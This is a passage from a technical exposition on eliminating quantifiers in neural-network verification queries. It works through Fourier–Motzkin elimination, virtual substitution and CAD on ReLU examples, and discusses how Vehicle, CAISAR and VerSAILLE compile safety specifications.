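The equation s = x − u removes s. The variable z has a different equation in each half of the "or", so the two halves have to be separated first. This is allowed because "there exists" distributes over "or": some u satisfies A ∨ B exactly when some u satisfies A or some u satisfies B. Substituting for z in each half leaves two conditions that contain only x and u:

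*Active:* ∃u (0 ≤ u ≤ 1 ∧ x − u ≥ 0 ∧ x − u ≤ 1)

*Inactive:* ∃u (0 ≤ u ≤ 1 ∧ x − u ≤ 0)

In the inactive case, z ≤ 1 becomes 0 ≤ 1, which is true and can be dropped. No equation containing u remains, so eliminating u requires a method for inequalities.

### Fourier–Motzkin elimination

Joseph Fourier found such a method in 1826, and Theodore Motzkin rediscovered it in 1936. It applies to a conjunction of linear inequalities, meaning a list in which all of them must hold. To eliminate u:

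1. Solve every inequality that contains u for u. Each becomes either a lower bound (l ≤ u) or an upper bound (u ≤ h).
2. For every lower bound l and every upper bound h, write down l ≤ h. If either bound is strict, write l < h.
3. Delete the inequalities that contain u and keep the ones that never did.

Any u that satisfies the original list lies between all its lower and upper bounds, so every new inequality holds. Conversely, if every lower bound is at most every upper bound, then the midpoint between the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound is a suitable u. Lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics use this midpoint as the witness in their proof. If u has only lower bounds, there are no pairs and its inequalities disappear, since a large enough u satisfies them all.

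In the active case, u has the lower bounds 0 and x − 1 and the upper bounds 1 and x. That gives four pairs:

| | Upper bound 1 | Upper bound x |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound 0 | 0 ≤ 1, always true | 0 ≤ x |
| Lower bound x − 1 | x − 1 ≤ 1, so x ≤ 2 | x − 1 ≤ x, always true |

The active case therefore reduces to 0 ≤ x ≤ 2. In the inactive case, the lower bounds are 0 and x and the only upper bound is 1, which gives 0 ≤ 1 and x ≤ 1. Joining the two cases with "or" gives

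(0 ≤ x ≤ 2) ∨ (x ≤ 1), or simply x ≤ 2.

Negative values of x satisfy this condition because the calculation has not yet applied the range of x. For a negative disturbance, the network outputs 0 whatever the correction is.

### The query that remains

With u gone, the property "for all x in [0,2] there exists u in [0,1] with f(x, u) ≤ 1" becomes "for all x in [0,2], x ≤ 2". It has a single quantifier block, so the verifier negates it as usual and passes the solver the query

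0 ≤ x ≤ 2 ∧ x > 2.

The query is UNSAT, which proves the property.

For disturbances in [0,3], the query is 0 ≤ x ≤ 3 ∧ x > 2. The solver returns SAT, perhaps with x = 3, which is a real counterexample because no permitted correction is enough for it. Anyone who trusts the elimination can check the counterexample with one comparison against x ≤ 2 instead of a complete verification run.

Elimination can also remove the outer quantifier, which allows the range of disturbances to be unknown. If disturbances lie in [0, b], the property fails exactly when ∃x (0 ≤ x ≤ b ∧ x > 2). The lower bounds on x are 0 and 2 (strict), and the upper bound is b. Pairing each lower bound with the upper bound gives 0 ≤ b and 2 < b, which together mean b > 2. So for b ≥ 0, the property holds exactly when b ≤ 2, and [0, 2] is the largest range of disturbances that the correction can handle. Separate solver queries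 for b = 2 and b = 3 would show only that the limit is at least 2 and less than 3.

### Trying finitely many test points

Fourier–Motzkin handles only conjunctions, so the "or" of the ReLU had to be split into separate cases. Loos and Weispfenning's virtual substitution works without splitting the "or". It replaces "there exists u" with a finite list of expressions to try for u.

To see why a finite list is enough, fix x. Each inequality changes its truth value only where u crosses its bound, so the formula is true on finitely many intervals of u. If one of these intervals has no left end, the formula is true for all sufficiently small u, and −∞ serves as a test point. Any other interval starts where the formula switches from false to true as u increases. Because the formula is built from "and" and "or" without "not", it can switch this way only if one of its parts does. Only lower bounds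 and equations can switch this way, so it is enough to test −∞ and the values at which they become true.

Before elimination, the worked formula is

0 ≤ u ∧ u ≤ 1 ∧ [(u ≤ x ∧ u ≥ x − 1) ∨ u ≥ x].

Its lower bounds on u are 0, x − 1 and x. The test point −∞ violates 0 ≤ u. The other three give:

| Test point | Formula after substitution | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | (0 ≤ x ∧ 0 ≥ x − 1) ∨ 0 ≥ x | x ≤ 1 |
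| u = x − 1 | 0 ≤ x − 1 ∧ x − 1 ≤ 1 | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 |
| u = x | 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 |

Joining the three with "or" gives x ≤ 2 again.

One can also start from +∞ and move down, testing the upper bounds, which here are 1 and x. For u = 1 the formula reduces to x ≤ 2, and u = x adds nothing. The two directions can give different numbers of test points, so the lecture notes recommend computing both lists and using the shorter one.

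The result contains one copy of the formula for each test point, like unrolling over a finite set of corrections. Unrolling over the earlier set {0, 1} could prove properties with u in [0,1] but could not refute them. The test points depend on x and cover every case, so the new formula is equivalent to the original and can also refute properties.

When a bound is strict, the test point must lie just past it. If the output must be less than 1, the active case contains u > x − 1, which u = x − 1 does not satisfy. The test point is therefore x − 1 + ε, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small positive number. The substitution is called virtual because fixed rules replace each comparison involving ε or −∞ with an ordinary one, so neither symbol reaches the solver.

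| Condition | With u = −∞ | With u = t + ε |
|---|---|---|
| u < c or u ≤ c | true | t < c |
| u > c or u ≥ c | false | t ≥ c |
| u = c | false | false |

With t = x − 1, the condition 0 ≤ u becomes x − 1 ≥ 0 and u ≤ 1 becomes x − 1 < 1, so this test point contributes 1 ≤ x < 2. The test points 0 and x contribute x < 1 and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. The condition for an output below 1 is therefore x < 2, so a disturbance of exactly 2 is a counterexample to the strict version of the property.

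Using ∞ and ε also shortens the list of expressions to test. An earlier version of the method by Weispfenning tested every boundary value, the numbers one above and one below it, and the midpoint between every two boundaries, which gives up to 250 expressions for 20 inequalities. With ∞ and ε, Loos and Weispfenning need at most 21, or at most 11 when testing from whichever direction needs fewer.

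### How fast formulas grow

Fourier–Motzkin produces the most inequalities when half of the bounds are lower and half are upper. Twenty inequalities then become 10 × 10 = 100. If all of these contain the next variable and again split evenly, eliminating it gives 50 × 50 = 2,500, and eliminating a third variable in the same way gives 1,250 × 1,250 = 1,562,500. Starting with n inequalities, m such rounds produce 4(n/4)^(2^m) inequalities, so the growth is doubly exponential in the number of variables eliminated. Many of the new inequalities follow from others, and practical implementations try to delete them.

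Within one quantifier block, formulas grow more slowly under virtual substitution than under Fourier–Motzkin. *FMplex* (2023) explains how closely the two methods correspond on a conjunction. Substituting one lower bound for u amounts to assuming that it is the largest lower bound. It must then be at least as large as the other lower bounds and no larger than any upper bound, which takes no more inequalities than the original conjunction. In the active case above, assuming that 0 is the larger lower bound gives 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and assuming that x − 1 is the larger gives 1 ≤ x ≤ 2. Fourier–Motzkin covers both assumptions in one long conjunction, while virtual substitution produces a short conjunction for each and joins them with "or".

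The next "there exists" can then move inside the "or", and the method processes each short conjunction separately. With 20 inequalities and 11 test points, there are at most 11 copies after the first variable, 121 after the second and 1,331 after the third, each with at most 20 inequalities. The total after the third step is at most 26,620 inequalities, compared with more than 1.5 million for Fourier–Motzkin.

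Weispfenning had already proved in *The complexity of linear problems in fields* (1988) that linear formulas can be decided in doubly exponential time and exponential space. Loos and Weispfenning state more precisely which feature of the formula causes which growth in the time bound:

| Feature of the formula | Growth of the worst-case time bound |
|---|---|
| length | polynomial |
| number of quantified variables | exponential |
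| number of quantifier blocks | doubly exponential |

Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2024), in *Quantified Linear and Polynomial Arithmetic Satisfiability via Template-based Skolemization*, call elimination doubly exponential and therefore practically infeasible. This description is accurate when the number of quantifier blocks is unbounded. But the alternating network properties described earlier have two blocks, and the verifier only has to eliminate the inner one, since the solver can search over the outer one. The complexity that matters for these properties is exponential in the number of inner variables.

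Loos and Weispfenning found that memory ran out before time did, and they describe the size of the intermediate and final formulas as the bottleneck. Some linear test problems exceeded the available storage. Simplification helped a great deal. In one test, a basic simplifier cut the number of atomic formulas from 30 to 18 with the older, longer lists and from 20 to 8 with the shorter ones. The choice of algorithm also matters. The algorithm in Monniaux's *A Quantifier Elimination Algorithm for Linear Real Arithmetic* (2008) calls an SMT solver as a subroutine during elimination. Every other implementation in his comparison failed on some program-analysis examples that his algorithm solved easily.

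### Why each alternation forces a reorganisation

Virtual substitution stays manageable because "there exists" can be moved into an "or", but a quantifier alternation prevents this. After the inner ∃ block is eliminated, the formula is a long "or" of copies. To eliminate a "for all x" in front of it, the algorithm has to negate the formula, which turns the "or" into an "and". "There exists" does not distribute over "and". For example, some number is positive and some number is negative, but no number is both. According to lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics (2017), this is why the method has doubly exponential complexity.

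The copies now share one x, so the algorithm has to treat them as a single formula and collect test points from all of them. Starting again with 20 inequalities, the upper limits are:

| Variables eliminated | All in one block | Alternating after every variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 220 |
| 2 | 2,420 | 24,420 |
| 3 | 26,620 | about 298 million |

The alternating formula in the second row has 220 inequalities and therefore up to 111 test points, and each test point produces a copy of all 220 inequalities.

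Fourier–Motzkin also has trouble with alternation because it works only on conjunctions. The worked result (0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 2) ∨ (x ≤ 1), left unsimplified, has the negation (x < 0 ∨ x > 2) ∧ (x > 1), which must be expanded into a disjunction of conjunctions before the next elimination step. This example produces only two conjunctions, but negating ten cases with 20 inequalities each would produce 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion. Repeating this after every alternation gives a running time that no fixed number of stacked exponentials can bound.

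Some of the doubly exponential growth is unavoidable with any algorithm, because the answer itself can be that long. Davenport, in *On the Brown–Davenport construction*, shows how alternating quantifiers can compose a function with itself using very few symbols. Let Φ(x, y) express y = g(x). Then y = g(g(x)) is equivalent to

∃z ∀a ∀b [((a = x ∧ b = z) ∨ (a = z ∧ b = y)) → Φ(a, b)].

The formula contains Φ only once but applies it to both steps, from x to z and from z to y. Each repetition of the construction adds only a fixed number of symbols, but k repetitions compose the function 2^k times.

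The "tent" function T(x) = 1 − |2x − 1| on [0,1] shows how this construction affects a linear formula. T rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so T(x) = ½ has two solutions, ¼ and ¾. T(T(x)) = ½ has four, and each further application of T doubles the number. Five rounds of the construction apply T 32 times, which gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, isolated solutions. In a quantifier-free formula whose only variable is x, each inequality can change its truth value at only one point, so an equivalent formula needs billions of inequalities. The short formula with quantifiers has ten quantifier blocks, far more than any of the network properties.

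### Neurons that the eliminated variable reaches

For neural networks, most of the computation in quantifier elimination comes from the ReLU constraints. If a neuron does not depend on u, its constraint does not contain u and can be moved outside the scope of "there exists u". A neuron that is always active or always inactive contributes an equation, which substitution removes. But an unstable neuron that depends on u adds an "or" to the part of the formula that elimination has to process. With k such neurons, there are up to 2^k combinations of active and inactive states.

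Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, describes a whole network in this way. For each activation pattern, the constraints on the network's variables are linear and define a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. N neurons have 2^N patterns, and projecting the union of the patterns' polyhedra onto the inputs and outputs gives the possible input–output pairs. Many patterns may be impossible. For example, if all k neurons depend on the same number x − u and differ only in their biases, at most k + 1 patterns can occur, because x − u crosses their thresholds one after another as it increases.

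A small change to the worked example makes all 2^k patterns possible. Let a single correction u in [0,1] act on k separate disturbances, and require

ReLU(x₁ − u) + … + ReLU(x_k − u) ≤ 1.

Whatever u is, each xᵢ can lie on either side of it, so the neurons can be active in any combination. A larger u never increases the sum, which means that a suitable u exists exactly when u = 1 works. For k = 2, writing this out without ReLU gives

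x₁ ≤ 2 ∧ x₂ ≤ 2 ∧ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3.

In general, the sum of xᵢ − 1 over every non-empty set of disturbances must be at most 1, which gives one inequality per set. None is redundant, because the inequality for a given set is the only tight one when the disturbances in that set are all equal and sum to exactly the limit, and the others are well below 1. A quantifier-free formula in the disturbances alone therefore needs 1,023 inequalities for ten neurons and about a billion for thirty.

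Keeping the ReLUs in the formula avoids this blow-up. Loos and Weispfenning describe the same problem for absolute values, where expanding k nested ones multiplies the number of atomic formulas by more than 2^k, and they mention the maximum as a similar case. They suggest using the expanded formula only to find the test points, then substituting these into the short original. In the example with k disturbances, the upper bounds on u are 1, x₁, …, x_k. For ten neurons, substituting these bounds gives 11 copies of the short formula, with at most 110 ReLUs in total. The solver can encode these ReLUs with fresh variables, as it does for any network.

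The direction of the search matters even more here than it did for one neuron. The lower bounds on u include one for every non-empty set of active neurons, so starting from −∞ would require over a thousand test points for the same ten neurons. The saving from starting at +∞ also depends on all the weights having the same sign. With mixed signs, some activation patterns turn the limit on the sum into an upper bound on u and others into a lower bound, and there can be exponentially many of each.

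The position of the eliminated variable therefore matters more than the size of the network. A variable that occurs only in the specification does not affect any neurons, so compilers can eliminate it with little computation before they encode the network. A variable that enters the first layer can influence every neuron after it. Ren and colleagues found that existing elimination tools could not process a network's full encoding directly, so they simplified it layer by layer.

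### Polynomials, sigmoid and tanh

Quantifiers can also be eliminated when variables multiply each other, as they do in network repair. Alfred Tarski showed this in the 1930s for real arithmetic with polynomials. According to Davenport and England (2015), the first remotely practicable method was cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which George Collins introduced in 1975. Its doubly exponential complexity later turned out to be inherent to the problem.

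CAD divides space into finitely many cells on which no polynomial in the formula changes sign, and arranges them in stacks over the space of the remaining variables. For example, the formula ∃u (u² < x) gives the polynomial u² − x. When x is negative, the polynomial is positive for every u, so the stack above each such x is a single cell where the condition fails. When x = 0, the polynomial is zero at u = 0 and positive elsewhere, so the condition fails there too. When x is positive, the polynomial has two roots, ±√x, and is negative between them. The algorithm tests one sample point in each cell, finds that only the stacks over positive x contain a cell where the condition holds, and returns x > 0.

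Virtual substitution can sometimes replace CAD. It works without change if the eliminated variable occurs only linearly, even when the other variables have higher powers, and later extensions handle quantified variables of low degree. Loos and Weispfenning tried it on a problem of this kind with two free variables. It took about one second and returned 66 atomic formulas. Collins's original method had needed about 102 seconds and returned 649, while an improved version of CAD needed about 8 seconds and returned only 4. The sizes are a more reliable comparison than the timings, which come from different computers. All three answers are equivalent, but the shortest would probably be the best for a solver to continue with.

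Networks with sigmoid or tanh activations go beyond polynomials because both functions contain the exponential function. Formulas with exponentials do not always have a quantifier-free equivalent in the same language, and no known algorithm decides all of them. A single sigmoid at the output can be removed because σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) always increases. For example, σ(x − u) ≤ 0.5 is equivalent to x − u ≤ 0, and some u in [0,1] satisfies this exactly when x ≤ 1. This method no longer works once a later layer adds several sigmoids together.

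A verifier can replace each sigmoid with linear upper and lower bounds and eliminate variables from the approximate formula. Because the bounds allow several values for each neuron, the formula must cover all of those values with a "for all" inside "there exists u", which adds a third quantifier block. If the proof fails, the bounds may just have been too loose.

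## Eliminating variables before they reach the network

Quantifier elimination takes a lot of computation when the eliminated variable passes through unstable neurons. Many specifications also contain variables that can be eliminated without analysing any neurons. For example, an engineer writes a specification in metres or raw pixel values, and a line or two of arithmetic converts these into the network's inputs. A compiler can remove such variables with school algebra before a verifier encodes the network.

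### User variables and network variables

*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, by Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, distinguishes user variables, which the written specification quantifies over, from network variables, which stand for the network's inputs and outputs. In its opening example, a network f reads the sum and the difference of two user variables. The question is whether

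there exist a₀ > 0 and a₁ > 0 with f([a₀ + a₁, a₀ − a₁]) > 0.

A general-purpose SMT solver accepts any number of variables, so a compiler can declare a₀ and a₁ next to the inputs x₀ and x₁ and the output y, and add the equations x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁. VNN-LIB allows only the network variables. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey trace this restriction to the verifiers, most of which compute bounds layer by layer from a fixed list of inputs. The compiler therefore has to solve the two equations. Adding them gives a₀ and subtracting them gives a₁:

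a₀ = 0.5(x₀ + x₁), a₁ = 0.5(x₀ − x₁).

With these values substituted, the query contains only network variables:

0.5(x₀ + x₁) > 0 ∧ 0.5(x₀ − x₁) > 0 ∧ y > 0.

If f is the small network from the earlier sections, then y = ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and a solver may return x₀ = 1, x₁ = 0, y = 1. Substituting these values into the two solved equations recovers a₀ = a₁ = 0.5.

The elimination takes little computation because the network's constraints do not contain a₀ or a₁. The compiler processes only two equations and two inequalities, regardless of the size of f.

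### The embedding gap

A program that uses a neural network normally has code on either side of it. An embedding function converts meaningful quantities into normalised inputs, and an unembedding function converts the outputs back. The 2025 paper *Vehicle* divides a safety proof for such a program into three parts:

1. The program is safe if its learned component has some property Φ, stated in meaningful units.
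2. The component has property Φ if the bare network has some property Ξ, stated in normalised numbers.
3. The network has property Ξ.

Interactive theorem provers, in which a person builds a proof that the software checks, are good at the first part, and network verifiers are good at the third, but neither suits the second. Verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary conversion code, and theorem prover users would have to write out Ξ by hand, possibly over tens of thousands of inputs with no individual meaning. The paper calls this missing link the embedding gap.

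Its example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. The cross-wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. A network takes the current and previous sensor readings, s and p, and outputs a change in velocity c. A proof in Agda shows that the car never leaves the road if |c + 2s − p| < 1.25 whenever s and p both lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

The network, however, reads positions scaled from [−4, 4] to [0, 1], so its inputs are x₀ = (s + 4)/8 and x₁ = (p + 4)/8. Solving for the user variables gives s = 8x₀ − 4 and p = 8x₁ − 4. The condition can fail in two ways, too high or too low, so the compiler writes two queries:

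| | In metres | In network variables |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the current reading | −3.25 ≤ s ≤ 3.25 | 0.09375 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.90625 |
| Range of the previous reading | −3.25 ≤ p ≤ 3.25 | 0.09375 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.90625 |
| Violation in the first query | c + 2s − p ≤ −1.25 | 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75 |
| Violation in the second query | c + 2s − p ≥ 1.25 | 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≥ 5.25 |

A road engineer could review the middle column but would struggle to review the right one. An earlier preprint, *Vehicle* (2022), used the same car without normalisation, so its queries still contained the original ±3.25 and the compiler had little algebra to do.

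Some embeddings reach only a few points of the input space. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, a program encodes "yes" as 0.0 and "no" as 1.0. The exact constraint is x = 0 ∨ x = 1, but each disjunction makes verification require much more computation. Most users write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead and accept that the solver may return a value such as 0.97, which encodes neither answer.

### The steps of the compiler

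A robustness property may require that f(c + p) > 0 for every perturbation p of a known 28×28 image c, where the entries of p lie between −ε and ε. The Vehicle compiler processes this property as follows.

1. It negates the property as described earlier, which leaves "exists p" with −ε ≤ p ≤ ε and f(c + p) ≤ 0.
2. It replaces the application f(c + p) by a fresh output variable y, and adds a fresh input variable x with the equation x = c + p.
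3. It looks for an equation that it can solve for the user variable, finds p = x − c, and substitutes this everywhere. The range condition becomes −ε ≤ x − c ≤ ε.
4. It merges applications of the same network whose inputs are provably equal. Here there is only one.
5. It writes the remaining comparisons out pixel by pixel as a VNN-LIB query, which for this image means 1,568 bounds on the inputs and one condition on y.

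The second step also covers cases where one network feeds into another, as when a decoder takes an encoder's output as input. The equation for the decoder's input then contains an application of the encoder, so the compiler repeats the step on that equation and continues until no applications are left.

In the third step, the compiler treats the image as a single variable for as long as it can, so that one substitution can remove all 784 entries of p. If no equation gives the whole image, the compiler tries each row and then each pixel, using a separate variable for every part. The example with a₀ and a₁ needs this fallback because its input is a list built from individual entries and no single equation gives the vector a.

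Different branches of an "or" may give different solutions for a variable, so the compiler splits a formula such as "(v = x and …) or (v = x + 2 and …)" into two queries, one for each branch. When "and" joins two formulas that have each been split this way, the compiler has to combine every alternative from one with every alternative from the other, though it merges combinations that give the same solutions for the user variables.

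Sometimes the equations outnumber the user variables. For f([a, a]), the compiler gets x₀ = a and x₁ = a. It uses one equation to remove a, and the other becomes x₀ = x₁, which has to stay in the query. With the small network, f([a, a]) is always ReLU(0) = 0, so "f([a, a]) > 0" has no solution. Without the leftover equation, the solver could choose x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 0 and return SAT.

Merging, the fourth step, mostly saves time in the verifier. The specification "exists a with f(a) > 0 and f(a) < 1" applies f twice, and the second step creates a copy of the network for each application. Every extra copy can increase the solving time exponentially. The two arguments in this example are written identically, but f(u) and f(v) can also coincide because of a constraint u = v elsewhere in the specification. So the compiler waits until the user variables are gone and then treats the remaining equations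 as links between inputs. Two inputs joined by a chain of links are equal, and so are two tensors whose corresponding rows are all equal. In a deliberately awkward test case from Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, four applications of f to 2×2 inputs shrink to two.

The result is a tree of queries. Any "and" or "or" outside the quantifiers becomes a branching point, and each leaf holds a list of queries. At least one query in the list must be satisfiable, or none if the original quantifier was "forall". After the solver runs, Vehicle converts any counterexample back into the user's units.

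### Compilation times

Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey timed the compiler on a laptop processor, averaging ten runs and excluding type-checking. It compiled all ten ACAS Xu properties into a total of 42 queries in 0.470 seconds. Their specification of these properties uses real units such as radians and metres per second, and includes the normalisation.

They also compiled robustness and monotonicity for inputs of 100 to 6,000 elements. Compilation time grew linearly with the number of elements, which is asymptotically optimal because the output must contain at least one line per element.

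When tensor-level substitution was switched off and the compiler had to solve for each element separately, robustness quickly became impractical to compile, even for fairly small networks. The size of the problem explains why. A 28×28 image has 813 variables in the compiler's hierarchy (the image, 28 rows and 784 pixels). If the compiler has to search for an equation for each variable, and each search reads through 784 terms, it needs about 640,000 steps where one pass of 784 would have been enough. Ordinary Gaussian elimination on 784 equations can take on the order of 784³ steps, or about 482 million.

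These measurements cover only compilation, not how long a verifier then needs. Robustness and monotonicity are also favourable cases, because a single equation removes each image-sized variable. A specification that mixes individual pixels in many ways would be closer to the worst case, although the paper argues, plausibly, that people rarely write such specifications for large inputs.

### When no equation can be solved

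The published algorithm stops with an error called UninvertableInput if it has broken a user variable down to single numbers and still finds no equation for one of them. This can happen with very simple arithmetic. Suppose a network g has one input and the specification applies it to a + b, with a and b both in [0,1]. The only equation is x = a + b. The compiler can use it to replace a by x − b, which leaves

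0 ≤ x − b ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ b ≤ 1.

Now b occurs only in inequalities, so equation solving cannot remove it, but Fourier–Motzkin elimination can. The lower bounds on b are 0 and x − 1, and the upper bounds are 1 and x. Requiring each lower bound to be at most each upper bound gives 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, which is the expected range for the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1.

The 2025 paper *Vehicle* describes a compiler that uses both Gaussian elimination, which solves equations, and Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which handles inequalities, so that version should accept g(a + b). The algorithm in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* uses an unspecified equation solver and has no step for inequalities. The papers do not establish which description fits the current tool in such a case.

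The difference affects ordinary preprocessing such as image resizing, which Cordeiro and colleagues list among the common embedding functions. If each network input is the average of four pixels, its equation can eliminate only one of them, and the other three remain in inequalities. Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes these three with little computation because the pixels behind one input do not occur in the constraints for another. If every pixel lies in [0,1], elimination leaves the constraint that each average lies in [0,1].

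The equation solver sets a second limit. A solver for linear equations supports only linear conversions, and a quadratic conversion needs one for quadratic equations. Even then, the resulting query may contain non-linear constraints, which few network verifiers support.

Rounding can also break an inversion that is correct for real numbers. In the opening example, let a₀ = 1 and a₁ = 10⁻²⁰. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds both a₀ + a₁ and a₀ − a₁ to 1, so the solved equation returns a₁ = 0.5(1 − 1) = 0. The original specification permits this input, but the compiled query requires a₁ > 0 and so excludes it. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey claim soundness for a number type only if the equation solver is sound for that type, and a solver for real algebra is not sound for floating point.

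### Moving the conversion into the network

A compiler can avoid solving equations by adding the conversion to the network. For the opening example, it would put a layer that computes a₀ + a₁ and a₀ − a₁ in front of f. The inputs of the enlarged network are then a₀ and a₁, so VNN-LIB can refer to them. This also works for g(a + b), because the compiler doesn't have to invert anything.

*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) takes this approach. It describes a verification platform whose specifications are written in a language derived from WhyML. CAISAR translates some expressions in a specification into ONNX operators, the building blocks of the standard file format for networks. Verifiers tend to support these operators better than the richer constructs of a query language. CAISAR can also combine several networks into one, so that a specification can refer to all of them. The paper does not settle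 how much of a specification should be inside the network.

Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey object to merged networks for two reasons. The user verifies a different file from the one that goes into the product, and the verifier can no longer detect that two parts of the merged network are copies of one smaller network, so it cannot share information between them. Both objections are valid, but the first seems minor for a layer that only adds and subtracts, because a reader can quickly check the change.

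They also list limits of the existing specification languages in CAISAR and in DNNV, a Python-based framework. User variables must be network inputs, either directly or after a restricted set of conversions, which rules out normalisation in general. Quantifiers are not free-standing parts of the language, so users cannot easily quantify over several rows of an input, for example. A specification can apply only one network, and only once. This last limit is overstated for CAISAR today, since users can compose networks by merging them. The compilation algorithms of both tools are unpublished, which makes a closer comparison with Vehicle difficult.

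### An inner quantifier that stays outside the network

After negation, the user variables are all under "there exists", and so, implicitly, are the network variables. The compiler shortens this single block, but nothing described so far reduces the number of quantifier blocks. If the compiler finds a "forall" inside the block, it raises the alternation error described earlier, before trying to eliminate any variables.

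Some alternating properties would nevertheless yield to the same cheap algebra. Suppose a second device behind the small network can remove a further amount t from whatever disturbance is left, and at most 1 may remain:

for all x in [0,2] and u in [0,1] there exists t in [0,1] with f(x, u) − t ≤ 1.

This has the form ∀∃. But t acts on the output of f and never enters it. Writing z for the output, the inner part is

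∃t (0 ≤ t ≤ 1 ∧ z − 1 ≤ t).

The lower bounds on t are 0 and z − 1, and the upper bound is 1, so the condition reduces to z ≤ 2. This leaves the ordinary property that f(x, u) ≤ 2 on the given ranges, which is true because x − u never exceeds 2. Eliminating t did not depend on f containing a ReLU, and the calculation would be the same for a network of any size.

An inner variable can generally be eliminated before the query reaches the network if it occurs only in linear comparisons with the network's inputs and outputs, and not in the argument of any network. For example, "for every input there exists a threshold t with y₁ < t < y₂" means that y₁ < y₂ for every input. The amount of computation depends on how many comparisons contain the variable.

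The published Vehicle algorithm does not include this elimination step and rejects both examples. A user can eliminate the variables by hand and submit the result. A compiler could also try this automatically before rejecting a property, which would avoid the error for properties like these without changing VNN-LIB or the verifiers. Elimination would not help with the correction u, because the network's input depends on it.

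### Quantifiers in control contracts

A safety guarantee for a controller that may run forever involves more quantifiers than any of the properties above. It covers every starting state, every number of control steps, and every moment between steps. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) handles all of these before it queries the network.

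The VerSAILLE method starts from a control envelope, a rule that says which actions are allowed in each state without choosing between them. Someone must already have proved the envelope safe in differential dynamic logic, which can describe programs that interact with physical motion. Verification then only requires showing that the network always chooses an allowed action.

In their running example, a car follows another at distance p with relative velocity v, and the network chooses a new relative acceleration a⁺. The envelope always allows full braking, −B. It allows zero acceleration if p and v satisfy a certain condition, and any other acceleration between −B and A if a further condition C holds. "The envelope allows a⁺" contains a hidden "there exists", because it means that some run of the envelope ends with the acceleration a⁺. For the third option, this is

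∃a (−B ≤ a ≤ A ∧ C(p, v, a) ∧ a⁺ = a).

The equation removes a, which leaves −B ≤ a⁺ ≤ A ∧ C(p, v, a⁺). The ModelPlex method derives a formula like this, called a controller monitor, for the whole envelope.

An invariant, which every step preserves, takes care of the unlimited number of steps. For the car, it is p > 0 ∧ 2Bp ≥ v², which says that full braking would still prevent a crash. With B = 100 and a relative speed of 100, for instance, the distance must be at least 50. The query for the network is then

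invariant ∧ ¬monitor,

where the network computes a⁺ from p and v. If the answer is UNSAT, the car is safe on a trip of any length. A SAT answer shows that the network leaves the envelope somewhere, which need not cause a crash if the envelope is stricter than necessary.

The query has no quantifier alternation because the existence of a safe action is proved separately. The proof about the envelope, which always permits braking, establishes that every safe state has a safe action. The network supplies an action, so the verifier does not have to search for one.

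General quantifier elimination plays almost no part in this step. Teuber and colleagues note in a footnote that they can assume a quantifier-free query because real arithmetic admits quantifier elimination, but all the queries they cared about were already quantifier-free. Their results therefore support careful design of the contract, but provide no evidence of how well a general elimination algorithm would perform at this step.

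The queries are still too complicated for ordinary verifiers because they contain polynomials such as v² and combine "and" and "or" freely. A second method, Mosaic, encloses each polynomial constraint between linear bounds and splits the input space into non-overlapping regions. For each region, it collects all the unsafe outputs in one query. In a case study on aircraft collision avoidance, rewriting the formula as DNNV does could produce up to 39 trillion combinations, while Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries.

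Since the linear bounds are approximate, a counterexample from the verifier may be spurious. Mosaic therefore checks the region around the counterexample in which every neuron keeps its state. The network is a single linear function in that region, so Mosaic can substitute that function for the outputs and give an SMT solver the original polynomials with only the network's inputs as variables. The size of the resulting formula does not depend on the size of the network.

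Teuber and colleagues tested eight collision-avoidance networks with 270 ReLU neurons each, one for each previous advisory they considered, against intruders in level flight. They proved two networks safe, in about 20 minutes each. One of these proofs succeeded only because the exact check ruled out spurious counterexamples. The other six networks were unsafe. Each had between about 5,000 and 49,000 counterexample regions, and listing them all took roughly four to five and a half hours per network. In one failure, the previous advisory was to climb, the network then advised a descent, and the two aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

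## Eliminating variables that pass through the network

The correction u in f(x, u) = ReLU(x − u) is an input of the network, so eliminating it can require up to 2^k cases if k unstable neurons depend on it. In experiments from 2019, exact elimination with one tool became difficult at around nine unstable neurons. Approximate methods scale further, and an approximation can settle a property with alternating quantifiers if its error is in the right direction.

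### Output ranges and preimages

The solutions of a network's encoding are all the possible runs of the network, each with its inputs, neuron values and outputs. Eliminating different groups of variables gives different projections of this set:

| Variables eliminated | Variables kept | Result for f with x in [0,2] and u in [0,1] |
|---|---|---|
| inputs and neurons | output y | the range, 0 ≤ y ≤ 2 |
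| neurons and output, after requiring y ≤ 1 | x and u | the preimage of "at most 1", x − u ≤ 1 |
| neurons, output and u, after requiring y ≤ 1 | x | the disturbances that some correction can handle, x ≤ 2 |

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that the network maps into it. Computing it exactly requires little more than substitution, because the inputs determine every neuron's value, but the substitution must be repeated for every activation pattern. Since each pattern corresponds to a polyhedron, the preimage of a set defined by linear inequalities is a union of polyhedra, at most one per pattern.

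The last row of the table is the projection of the preimage onto the x-axis. A verifier can therefore handle "there exists u" by first computing the preimage and then projecting out u. Only the first step involves the network. The second works on a list of polyhedra, which Fourier–Motzkin elimination can process one at a time.

### Exact elimination on an ACAS Xu network

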